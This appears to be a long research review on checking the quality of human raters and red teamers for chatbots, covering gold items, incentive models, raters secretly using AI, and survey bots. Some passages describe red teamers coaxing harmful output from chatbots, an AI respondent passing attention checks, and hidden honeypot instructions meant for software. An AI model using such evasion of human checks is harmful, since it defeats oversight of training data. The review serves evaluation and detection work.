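Most of these tests treat the researchers' opinion as the right answer. Suppose Meta's team had preferred the worse answer in six of the 31 grading questions, perhaps because those answers contained medical errors that nobody on the team noticed. An applicant who judged all 31 correctly would match the team on only 25 and fail, while one who made the same six mistakes would get full marks. If the people who passed later reported that a new chatbot gave good medical answers, that would be weak evidence, because the test had selected them for missing the same errors as the team.

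Even a typical researcher might fail such a test. In the 2020 summarisation project, two researchers agreed only 73% of the time, below InstructGPT's 75% cut-off. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The two projects involved different tasks, but a pass mark near 75% probably excludes some people merely for disagreeing on close calls.

The researchers' defence is that they wanted raters to apply the researchers' standards rather than give independent opinions. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The 2019 project shows what can happen when raters and researchers do not agree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, by using raters who shared their standards, they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences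 as well as the raters'.

This is a good defence of the ratings as training data, but it is weak if the developer also cites the same raters as evidence that the public will like the result. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by asking the unscreened raters to evaluate InstructGPT too, and they preferred it to GPT-3 by a margin similar to that of the screened raters. OpenAI also split its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

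So the results did not depend much on which of these raters OpenAI used. However, all of them came from the same suppliers, and OpenAI wrote the rating instructions, so a mistake in them could affect all the raters. The comparison also does not resolve the perspectivist objection that agreement tests can exclude people with reasonable minority views.

Once raters have passed a test, removing more of them for disagreement may achieve little. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers who agreed less often with the researchers, their reward model did not become more accurate. The researchers had already dismissed the worst performers, so this result is not evidence against entry tests.

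It is hard to know whether developers still hire this way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information on how OpenAI chose raters for GPT-4 and later work.

### How many answers an expert would have to check

A developer can also have an expert review each rater's finished work, but for preferences the expert has to check many ratings to tell a careful rater from someone who is guessing. If 70% of people would prefer one answer and 30% the other, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while someone who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time.

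In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many answers an employer would need to check to tell a fully committed rater from one who often guesses. Three of the four datasets required 100 to 500 answers, even with the best possible statistical test. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If each rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to review a few hundred of them per rater. The researchers point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the rating, but would then need a way to check the experts.

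Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. This takes far fewer checks if careless raters choose at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass, as with any retest.

### Why effort settles near the pass mark

Developers can also use gold items if they can find pairs with a clear winner. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a principal-agent model to study how a rater would respond to them. Economists use such models when an employer pays for work but cannot see how hard the worker tries. In the model, the company first announces a base payment, a pass mark and a bonus for passing. The rater then decides how hard to work by weighing the expected pay against the effort.

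In the simplest case, each gold item gives a score that varies around the rater's effort, *θ*, with a standard deviation of 1. The rater earns the bonus, *W*, if the average score on *n* gold items reaches the pass mark, *τ*. The expected gain from a little more effort is:

*W* × √(*n*/2π) × exp(−*n*(*θ* − *τ*)²/2)

The gain from extra effort follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark that becomes taller and narrower as *n* grows. Extra effort helps someone just above the pass mark a lot, but it barely helps someone far above it, who would pass anyway. A rater who wants the bonus keeps adding effort only until the gain no longer outweighs the burden of trying harder. At that point (*θ* − *τ*)² = (ln *n* + *c*)/*n*, where *c* depends on the bonus and the burden of effort. As *n* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so effort settles just above the pass mark.

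The table shows this calculation for a task with two labels. The pass mark is 80%, the bonus is $10, and the rater would give up $5 to avoid trying on every item. The rater guesses on items where they don't try.

| Gold items | Share of items on which the rater tries | Accuracy on gold items | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 92% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 75% | 87% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 83% | 0.4% |

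This rater tries less when there are more gold items, because luck matters less on a longer test and the rater needs a smaller safety margin to pass. If the company wants people to make an effort on 83% of items, it has to raise the pass mark as it adds gold items.

The same behaviour makes longer tests less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. A rater who has a 90% chance of getting each item right, whatever the rules, misses an 80% pass mark 4.3% of the time with 20 gold items and less than 0.1% of the time with 100. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that when raters adjust their effort to the test, the chance of failing falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. They proved that this holds even if the company sets the pass mark and bonus so that the rater makes exactly the effort it wants, and that no other pass mark and bonus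 can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 100 gold items to 400 would reduce the chance of failing by a little more than half.

A company can do better by paying in proportion to the gold score instead of offering a single bonus. The loss from not being able to see effort then falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of gold items, so four times as many items would cut it to a quarter. Every extra correct answer earns something, so raters have a reason to keep trying at any score. With a pass mark, however, raters know what standard the company expects.

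Few raters calculate like this, and the model assumes that they know the rules and cannot recognise the gold items. The model is therefore better evidence of the incentive raters face than of how they behave. Still, a worker who has passed hundreds of checks could learn from experience how much care the checks require.

### Gold items chosen by a reward model

The model supports two of Appen's rules for gold items, that they should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose using a reward model to find such items. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability, *P*, that people will prefer the first. The company takes the pairs with the largest values of |*P* − ½|, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones.

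The researchers tested a reward model on six sets of preferences. In most sets, the model matched the recorded choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest. In one of the six sets, however, GPT-4 made the recorded choices instead of people. At a match rate of just over 90%, nearly one gold item in ten could have a disputed answer, so the expert review is worth its cost.

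They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer one in each. Two pairs were gold items, and people earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got both right. For half the participants, the gold items were pairs for which the reward model predicted the safer answer with near certainty. The others saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, like the instructed responses used in surveys.

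| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other items, passed | Accuracy on other items, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment is too small to show that real gold items are better at identifying good raters, as the researchers concluded, though this is plausible. Each person's accuracy is based on seven answers. Even if half of the people in each condition had passed, which would give the most precise estimate, the observed difference of four percentage points between the two gaps would have a standard error of about five points.

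One of the instructed questions was also flawed. It told people to select an answer with advice on humiliating a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who followed the main instructions would have failed it.

More generally, this method turns only easy items into gold. Even the experiment's seven other items were pairs with a fairly clear answer. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, the helpfulness reward model matched the raters on 80.7% of pairs where they thought one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw almost no difference. Developers need people most for the close cases, and they cannot use a reward model to find out who judges those well.

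A reward model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Stiennon and colleagues had raters edit summaries to improve them, then compared the two versions. When the improved version was shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If a developer took gold items from a reward model with this bias, careful raters who preferred the shorter answer could fail them. Gold items made from an older model's errors may also overstate how well a rater can find a newer model's subtler errors.

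### A language model as the standard

Some researchers compare all of a rater's work with a language model's answers. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) asked more than 40 students to match phrases in British car advertisements to a list of features. They then had a language model do the same task and scored each of the 44 annotator identities against the model's answers.

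The researchers first tested the language model by measuring its agreement with the students. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, compared with 0.64 among the students themselves. The second figure comes from only 108 tasks, so the researchers claimed only that the model was as reliable as one more student. The agreement may also be partly due to earlier AI assistance, because another language model had marked phrases in the advertisements before the students began, and its groupings had helped determine which features the students saw as options.

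Before screening, the researchers had decided to flag only people who agreed poorly with both the language model and other students. The rule flagged nobody, because few students had done the same tasks. The researchers then removed a pilot session with six answers (kappa 0.03) and a student with 24 answers (kappa 0.23) for poor agreement with the model alone. They checked these answers by hand and found that in both cases the rater had misread the task. The errors included linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

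The manual check makes the removals convincing, because a few disagreements with a language model would have been weak grounds for rejecting anyone, especially after the researchers had applied their planned rule and found no problem. They replaced the 30 answers with the model's own, and agreement between the model and the students rose from 0.687 to 0.693. This substitution was almost certain to raise agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the labels improved.

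A language model can therefore help an employer find people who have misunderstood the job, but it cannot show that a rater is better than the model. If the model is right on 85% of items, a rater who is right on every item will agree with it on only 85%. A rater who makes all the same mistakes as the model, or who pastes each question into it, will agree on 100%. The employer can learn whether a rater is better than the model only by having someone check the items on which they disagree, as the researchers did here.

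### Experts, interviews and checks during the work

As chatbots improved, ordinary raters could no longer judge many of their answers, so developers began to recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists. Marketplaces such as Mercor supply these experts, and Mercor screens applicants partly through interviews run by an AI system. Such a system has the advantages of a structured interview because it can ask everyone the same questions and score the answers the same way. Only a comparison with the ratings that applicants later give would show how well their interview scores predict good rating.

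Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had asked many of its tutors, who rate and correct answers from its chatbot Grok, to take tests at short notice. The subjects included science, coding, finance, medicine and Grok's personality. Soon afterwards xAI dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of the team, and said it would hire more specialists. The company could have checked the tutors' finished work directly. The results of a test given at short notice also depend on who is free to take it.

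Inc. magazine reported in 2025, from internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled with large amounts of poor work on a project for Google in 2023 and 2024. The project was supposed to use experts, but according to the documents, some contributors lacked the necessary knowledge and some submitted gibberish. Scale said it had safeguards to remove such work before customers received it, which would have made up for weak screening of the contributors.

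Other developers have checked work as it came in. Meta had content managers review the answers that Llama 2's annotators wrote. The managers approved good answers, corrected small mistakes, and sent the rest back with an explanation. In OpenAI's book-summarising project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave the first detailed feedback, and the first could reply. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI gave about 5% of tasks to ten raters each and compared their rankings.

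Letting raters reply to reviews is useful because the reviewer may be wrong. Their replies also give the developer a record of unclear instructions. Review costs more than gold items, but it also covers written answers and hard cases.

### What raters say about the tests

Raters often complain that companies test them without paying them or explaining the results. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of American data workers. It is based on a survey of 160 workers and on 15 interviews. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

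In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks had an estimated completion time, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. The sample is small, and organisations that campaign on working conditions ran the survey, so the percentages may not apply to data workers in general.

If these complaints are accurate, they affect what a score means as well as whether the system is fair. A rater may fail a gold item for lack of training or time, and dismissing the rater would fix neither. Unpaid tests also favour applicants who can afford to take them, and those applicants are not necessarily the best raters. OpenAI's 2020 project avoided both problems by paying for training and paying raters by the hour rather than by the comparison.

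Explaining every score would reveal some gold items. A company can reduce this problem by explaining only items it is about to retire, or by telling raters which kind of mistake they made and giving a new example.

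## Raters who use AI to do the rating, 2023 to 2026

Before chatbots became widely available, a rater who answered gold items correctly and explained the answers well had usually read the work. A rater can now paste a task into a chatbot and submit its fluent, often correct reply without judging the work. The gold item score then measures the chatbot instead of the rater.

A rater who judges 70% of replies correctly can improve on both gold items and ordinary work by copying a chatbot that judges 90% correctly. But copying removes the benefit of combining several raters' votes. If three raters were each right 90% of the time and judged independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. If they all copy the same chatbot, they make the same mistakes, and the majority vote is right only 90% of the time. The copied answers may also be useless if the employer wanted to know what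 people prefer.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways in which AI can get into online surveys, and all three are possible in rating work:

- A person helped by AI takes part but uses a chatbot for some of the answers.
- An AI agent sent by a person, who gives it a link, completes the task in a web browser.
- An agent running its own account finds and completes work on a platform without human involvement.

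The categories can overlap. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that an agent can hand control back to a person when it meets a test designed to block software.

### How many crowd workers used AI

In mid-2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 161 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, without mentioning AI (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). To estimate how many had used a chatbot, they trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before chatbots existed from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using three ways of counting, they estimated that between 33% and 35% of the summaries were AI-written.

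The researchers also recorded who copied and pasted text, information the classifier did not have. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries by people who had copied and pasted as AI-written, compared with 9% of the others. The gap supports the estimate, but the 55% figure also means that many people who copy and paste may be doing nothing wrong.

An earlier study on Mechanical Turk produced slightly higher estimates. Both studies used a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so AI use was probably less common in tasks that take only a few clicks.

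In a second study, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to reduce AI use. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, which combined three sets of instructions with three formats for the abstract. The instructions included either no request about AI use, a request for people to use their own words, or a direct request not to use AI. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or as an image.

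Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no request and no obstacle, and 15.9% with a direct request and an image. Each version had only about 80 participants, so this comparison is imprecise. But in an analysis of all nine groups, the direct request and both obstacles each significantly reduced AI use. Asking people to use their own words lowered it by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

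The image would be a weaker obstacle now, because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were writing the paper. Obstacles can also hide evidence of AI use. A researcher who disables copying and pasting, for example, can no longer treat it as a sign that a rater used AI.

Asking people afterwards whether they used AI misses most of those who did. The study's strict rules identified 31 of 720 people as almost certain users, and only 11 of them admitted it. Of the other 689, 31 also said they had used AI, so about 6% of all participants admitted it.

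The summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the others, and earlier research had found that this measure closely tracks people's judgements of quality. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1%. This may not matter to an employer who only wants good summaries, but it will mislead a researcher who wants to know how people summarise. The direct request not to use AI reduced the share of key terms that people kept.

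### The dispute over AI agents in surveys

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and gave answers that fitted an invented person's age, income and education. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer good evidence that a person answered the survey.

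Rothschild and colleagues replied that Westwood had shown only that an agent sent by a person can complete a survey. An agent running its own account would also have to build a believable history on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also objected that Westwood had not released the code, so nobody else could test the agent. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

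One of the reply's authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company, so both have a reason to defend online surveys. But they also co-wrote the study that found heavy AI use among Prolific's participants.

Gordon's opinion article *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* adds that Westwood never compared the agent with real people. The agent named nearly 75% of American state capitals correctly, and Gordon thinks most people would do far worse, so a score that high could reveal an AI. Gordon also argues that surveys pay too little to make large-scale fraud worthwhile. That argument is weaker for rating work, where some accounts earn enough that people buy or rent them.

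Gordon then led a Prolific-funded study of how often AI completes surveys in practice. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detection tool that Prolific had built flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flagged responses probably came from older, simpler bots.

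The researchers first tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. The evidence that it rarely flags people as AI is fairly strong. Even if every flagged response from the 12 companies had come from a person, the tool would have wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the responses. The evidence that it detects AI is weaker, because the 125 AI surveys came from five agents that each completed the survey 25 times, which is closer to five independent tests than to 125. If the tool failed to recognise an agent, it would count that agent's responses as human.

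Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others are academics who said the company had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the study, responded by pointing to Prolific's financial interest. Westwood also said that nobody could verify the results, because the company had not given outside researchers access to the tool.

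Each side has therefore withheld what the other would need to check its main result. Gordon has invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks, but an independent test of both would be more convincing.

The study offers little reassurance about people who get help from AI, a practice that is "relatively common" according to Gordon's article. In a 2024 sample cited by Westwood, 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. This is probably the more urgent problem for employers of raters, because it requires no special software and the person behind the account is real.

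### AI use by people who train chatbots

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. These contractors judge and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and some projects have more than 10,000 of them. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who admitted using AI, said they needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

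Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI text and very fast completion. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use GPTZero or any other AI-detection program because such programs "are not reliable". The reviewers may not use AI either, including Grammarly and AI translation.

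That last rule can prevent many false accusations. Suppose a suspicious phrase appears by chance in 1% of an honest contractor's comments. The phrase has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 comments. If the reviewer acts only after seeing it in eight comments, the chance of accusing this contractor falls to about 0.1%. The rule does not protect someone whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's, because that person will show the same signs repeatedly.

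The reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because knowing the reasons would help people hide their AI use. But an honest contractor who isn't told the reasons can't respond to them by explaining, for instance, that they always write that way. The employer could reduce this problem without revealing the clues by asking the contractor to explain a few of their judgements in a live conversation.

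Cox also interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose the worst answers to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. Gold items would easily reveal someone who did either all the time. A lone saboteur has little effect on a large project. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and one in 100 starts reversing every choice, the overall share falls only to 79.4%. The damage could be much greater on a specialist subject that only two or three raters cover.

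The practice extends beyond OpenAI's projects. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news report, describes a New Scientist investigation from July 2026. The investigation found that many people paid to train the most advanced AI models use chatbots such as ChatGPT to do their tasks, against company rules.

Infrapink and other users of an internet forum posted extracts from an unnamed article with two workers' accounts. A worker called Alice said that only the "sloppiest" AI users get caught, because a chatbot will avoid the usual signs if told to. Another, called Bob, said he had secretly used AI on the training platform Outlier before it promoted him to a job that included catching others who did so. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to a complete ban.

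None of these reports measures how many raters use AI. The number of dismissals would not show this either, because it depends on how hard reviewers look and how well raters hide their AI use. If Alice is right, the dismissals mainly remove careless users.

### What each check detects and whom it wrongly accuses

In many rating tasks, raters click on the better answer, which leaves no text for a detection program or a reviewer to examine. Checks on these tasks have to rely on other evidence, such as who is logged in or how the rater behaves.

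| Check | Person helped by AI | AI agent sent by a person | Agent running its own account | Whom it may wrongly accuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Misses | Misses if the account's owner sent it | Often detects | People with unusual or missing documents |
| Behavioural signals | Sometimes detects | Often detects | Often detects | Fast workers and people with unusual software |
| Human review of writing | Sometimes detects | Sometimes detects | Sometimes detects | People who write like a chatbot |
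| Supervised session | Usually detects during the session | Detects during the session | Detects | Nervous people, if the employer relies on scores |

An identity check confirms that a real person owns the account, which helps keep out an AI agent running its own account. It does not stop a verified pharmacist from pasting every question into ChatGPT.

Behavioural signals include typing speed, mouse movements, copying and details of the person's device. Gordon reports that CloudResearch's system detected every AI agent in its tests and correctly identified more than 99% of people. But on a project with 10,000 honest contractors, even a 0.5% false-alarm rate would mean 50 false accusations.

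Different checks can also flag different people. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In the main study, they disabled copying and pasting and added other checks, including a honeypot, an instruction in white text that people cannot see but software can read. Sixteen participants (1.6%) followed it. On a separate test for bots, 2.7% of all participants had a low score, but only two of those sixteen did. Several others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

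An employer who accused everyone with at least one warning sign would catch more AI users but also accuse more innocent people. A blind person's screen reader, for example, might read the honeypot instruction aloud. It is safer to treat a single warning sign as a reason to look more closely.

Screenshots can show AI use more directly. According to the forum extracts, Outlier used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' screens at random times, and Bob searched them for chatbots. If a chatbot is visible a fifth of the time and the program takes six screenshots an hour, there is a 74% chance that at least one screenshot from that hour will show the chatbot. But screenshots would miss a chatbot on the worker's phone, and they can record private messages or passwords.

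As with flags for harmful replies, a larger share of flags for AI use will be wrong when few raters use AI. Suppose a program that examines written comments flags 90% of raters who use AI and 5% of those who don't. If 300 of 1,000 raters use AI, about 11% of the flags are wrong, but if only 50 do, more than half are.

Human reviewers can make the same mistakes, and nobody will know their error rates unless the employer tests them. One of Cox's sources said that when reviewers ask each other whether a piece of work is AI-written, the answer is usually yes, but this does not show that they are right. The employer could check by giving them gold items, a mixture of comments written by chatbots and comments that people wrote under supervision.

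In a supervised session, the rater works while someone watches, in person or on a video call, or gives spoken answers. Rilla and colleagues consider this effective but warn about privacy. A session can show what a rater can do without AI, but not whether they use it when unsupervised.

Comparing a grader's supervised and ordinary scores can help detect AI use. Suppose a grader gets 37 of 40 gold items right at home and 28 of 40 under supervision. Fewer than one honest grader in 100 would show a gap this large by chance. But nerves could also explain it, so the grader should have a second session before losing the job.

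### Testing the person and the tool together

An employer can also let raters use AI and measure the quality of the work they produce with it. Veselovsky and colleagues caution against treating all AI use as cheating. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot to look up a dose and then checks the source may do better work than one who uses neither.

The employer needs to know whether the person adds anything to the tool. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of items. A careful grader corrects half of its mistakes but also wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 93.2%. A grader who accepts every answer scores 90%. The two graders are hard to tell apart with an ordinary test, because even with 100 gold items each score has a standard error of two and a half to three points.

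Items that the chatbot gets wrong make it much easier to tell the two graders apart. On 20 of these, the careful grader will correct about ten and the one who accepts everything will correct none. The test should also include items that the chatbot gets right, or people could pass by always choosing the opposite answer. An employer who bans AI can use the same items to find people who copy it, but needs enough of them to avoid accusing honest raters. Someone who gets half of these items right without AI has a 3% chance of missing five out of five, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing 20 out of 20.

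These items quickly go out of date as chatbots improve, and raters may use different chatbots that make different mistakes. Rilla and colleagues similarly warn that comprehension questions designed to defeat AI may stop some models but not others.

This approach does not work if the employer wants people's own preferences, because those have no right answer. The employer could instead randomly choose some raters to work under supervision and compare their ratings with the other raters'. Suppose supervised raters agree with a popular chatbot 65% of the time and unsupervised raters agree with it 80% of the time. If those who copy the chatbot agree with it every time and the rest behave like the supervised raters, the share who copy is (80 − 65) / (100 − 65), or about 43%. This is only a rough estimate, because supervision might change people's answers and the raters may not all use that chatbot.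 But the employer can use it to judge how far to trust the ratings without accusing any individual.

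## Checking whether red teamers are competent, 2022 to 2026

A red teamer's competence is harder to check than a rater's, because a red teamer may have nothing to hand in. Even a rater who copies a chatbot submits an answer to every item, and the employer can check some of those answers. If a red teamer spends two weeks on a system and finds no faults, the system may be sound or the red teamer may lack the skill to find its faults, and the report would be the same in either case. The employer also has less reason to question a red teamer's report than a rater's answers, because a developer about to release a system is glad to hear that it has no faults.

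### What it means to find nothing

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should reassure the employer. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a particular serious fault, and a red teamer finds such faults 70% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The probability that the red teamer finds nothing is 0.3 if the fault exists and 1 if it doesn't. After a null result, the chance that the fault exists is (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or 23%. If the red teamer finds only 20% of such faults, the chance is 44%, slightly below the 50% before the test.

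| Chance of a fault before the test | After a null result, tester finds 70% | After a null result, tester finds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 23% | 44% |
| 90% | 73% | 88% |

Hiring more people can make up for weak skill. If five testers each find 20% of faults, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the fault was as likely as not to exist before testing, there is still a 25% chance that it exists after all five find nothing. That is nearly as good as the result from one strong tester, but it assumes that the five search independently. If they all try the same things, the chance is 44%, the same as with only one of them.

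### The crowd workers of 2022

Red teamers in an early Anthropic study differed widely in how many attacks they attempted. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 Americans, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get chatbots to say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts.

Those figures measure how much people worked, not how well. To estimate skill, the researchers had an AI system score how harmful each chatbot reply was, took the most harmful reply in each conversation, and used a statistical model to rate each worker's effectiveness. Some workers were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. The researchers had assigned chatbots at random, so the better workers had not simply been given weaker ones. However, workers could choose their own topics, and some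 topics were easier, so topic choice may explain part of the difference.

Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whatever they found, so the pay rewarded quantity. Some reused one request many times with a few words changed. Ganguli and colleagues found that the most prolific and most effective workers had not distorted the comparison of different chatbots. This makes the results on which chatbot was safer more credible, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody found.

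People also disagreed about what counted as finding a fault. Three reviewers rated how successful the worker had been in each of 1,000 conversations, on the same five-point scale the workers had used to rate themselves. Agreement among the reviewers and the worker, corrected for chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker's own rating. If people disagree this much about which attempts succeeded, a tester's success rate depends heavily on who rates the attempts.

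Some attempts concerned technical subjects, and the researchers did not know whether the workers knew enough to judge if an alarming answer was accurate. None of the nearly 39,000 attempts tested the chatbots' ability to write computer code, although their training data had included code. A developer who counted only attempts would have missed this gap. Anthropic's own staff also found a kind of successful attack that was missing from the workers' data.

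Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations, and contrasted their crowd with the red team for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had selected for expertise in particular areas. Governments recruit in a similar way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. These experts praise the UK's AI Security Institute for sending recruiters to leading researchers, paying well above usual government rates and hiring quickly, which brought in people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A career at a leading laboratory is good evidence of technical ability, but it doesn't show what share of faults a person finds.

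### Error seeding

Software testers can estimate how many faults they have missed by planting extra ones in a program, a method Harlan Mills proposed in a 1972 report for IBM. As *Software Quality* explains, one member of the team inserts a known number of faults and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find 70 of 100 planted faults, they have probably found about 70% of the program's own faults too.

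If *S* is the number of planted faults, *v* the number of those that the tester finds and *n* the number of real faults found, the estimated total of real faults is:

*N* = *S* × *n* / *v*

If a tester finds seven of ten faults planted in a program and 21 real ones, the tester has probably found 70% of the real faults. The estimated total is therefore 30 real faults, with nine still in the program. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) says that the practical use of planting faults is to check the experts who test code for security.

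Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. A tester whose true find rate was anywhere between 35% and 93% could plausibly find seven of ten, so the program might contain from 23 to 60 real faults. If the tester had found 70 of 100 planted faults, the range would be about 27 to 35.

A short test is more useful for deciding whom to hire. If the employer plants ten faults and requires a candidate to find at least five, someone who finds 70% of faults on average passes 95% of the time, and someone who finds 20% passes 3% of the time. Good and bad red teamers may differ much more than good and bad raters do, and a larger difference takes fewer items to detect.

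Planted faults can also help estimate the chance that a program has a real fault when a tester reports none. Suppose a tester searches until they have found all ten planted faults, and finds no real one. If the program did contain one real fault, as hard to find as the others, each of the 11 would be equally likely to be found last, so the tester would miss the real one with probability 1/11. If the chance that the real fault exists was 50% before the test, it falls to 1/12, or about 8%. If the tester stops at the seventh planted fault instead, they would miss a real one with probability 4/11, and the chance that it exists falls only to about 27%.

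*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* gives the general formula. When a tester has found all *S* planted faults and no more than *k* real ones, the confidence that the program contains at most *k* real faults is *S* / (*S* + *k* + 1). An employer who wants 95% confidence that the program has no real faults would need to plant 19 faults, and the tester would have to find all of them and no real ones.

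An employer who cannot plant faults can have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists, then the first team found ten of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams found 25 different faults, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if some faults are easy and both teams find those, because the overlap then overstates the share of faults each team found.

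### Whether planted faults are as hard to find as real ones

All of this arithmetic except the comparison of two teams assumes that planted faults are representative of real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reviews several reasons to doubt this. People who make up errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and may not think of the kinds that people make without noticing. In studies of software, planting faults gave good estimates of how many easy faults were left but poor estimates for difficult ones.

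The resulting error can be large. If a program has 20 obvious faults and 35 subtle ones, a tester who finds 70% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones will find 14 + 7, or 21. If all ten planted faults are obvious, the tester will find about seven of them, and Mills's formula will again give an estimate of 30 real faults, although the program has 55.

Aurigemma and Panko tested the assumption on spreadsheets that students had built for a class exercise. The spreadsheets contained 97 natural errors. Other students inspected them without knowing how many errors there were, if any, and found 54 (56%). People in earlier experiments had usually found between 50% and 80% of planted errors, so natural and planted errors seem to be about equally hard for human inspectors to find.

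The result for software was very different. In an earlier test with 17 planted errors, the best automated tool had scored 84%. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two tools on the natural errors, and only five of 970 opportunities, or 0.5%, produced a useful warning. Most of the natural errors were planning mistakes. The student who built the spreadsheet had the wrong calculation in mind and typed it correctly, so the spreadsheet contained nothing odd for a tool to flag.

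The gap may be smaller in practice. The two studies mostly used different tools, and Aurigemma and Panko tested only the functions that flag suspicious cells. In a 2008 study of 50 working business spreadsheets, software found about 80% of the errors that the researchers recorded, although they spent little more than three hours on each spreadsheet and may have missed many errors that only a person would notice. Still, planted errors that test a person fairly could be useless for testing a program. Employers should be wary of using the same score for red teamers who work by hand and those who rely on automated tools.

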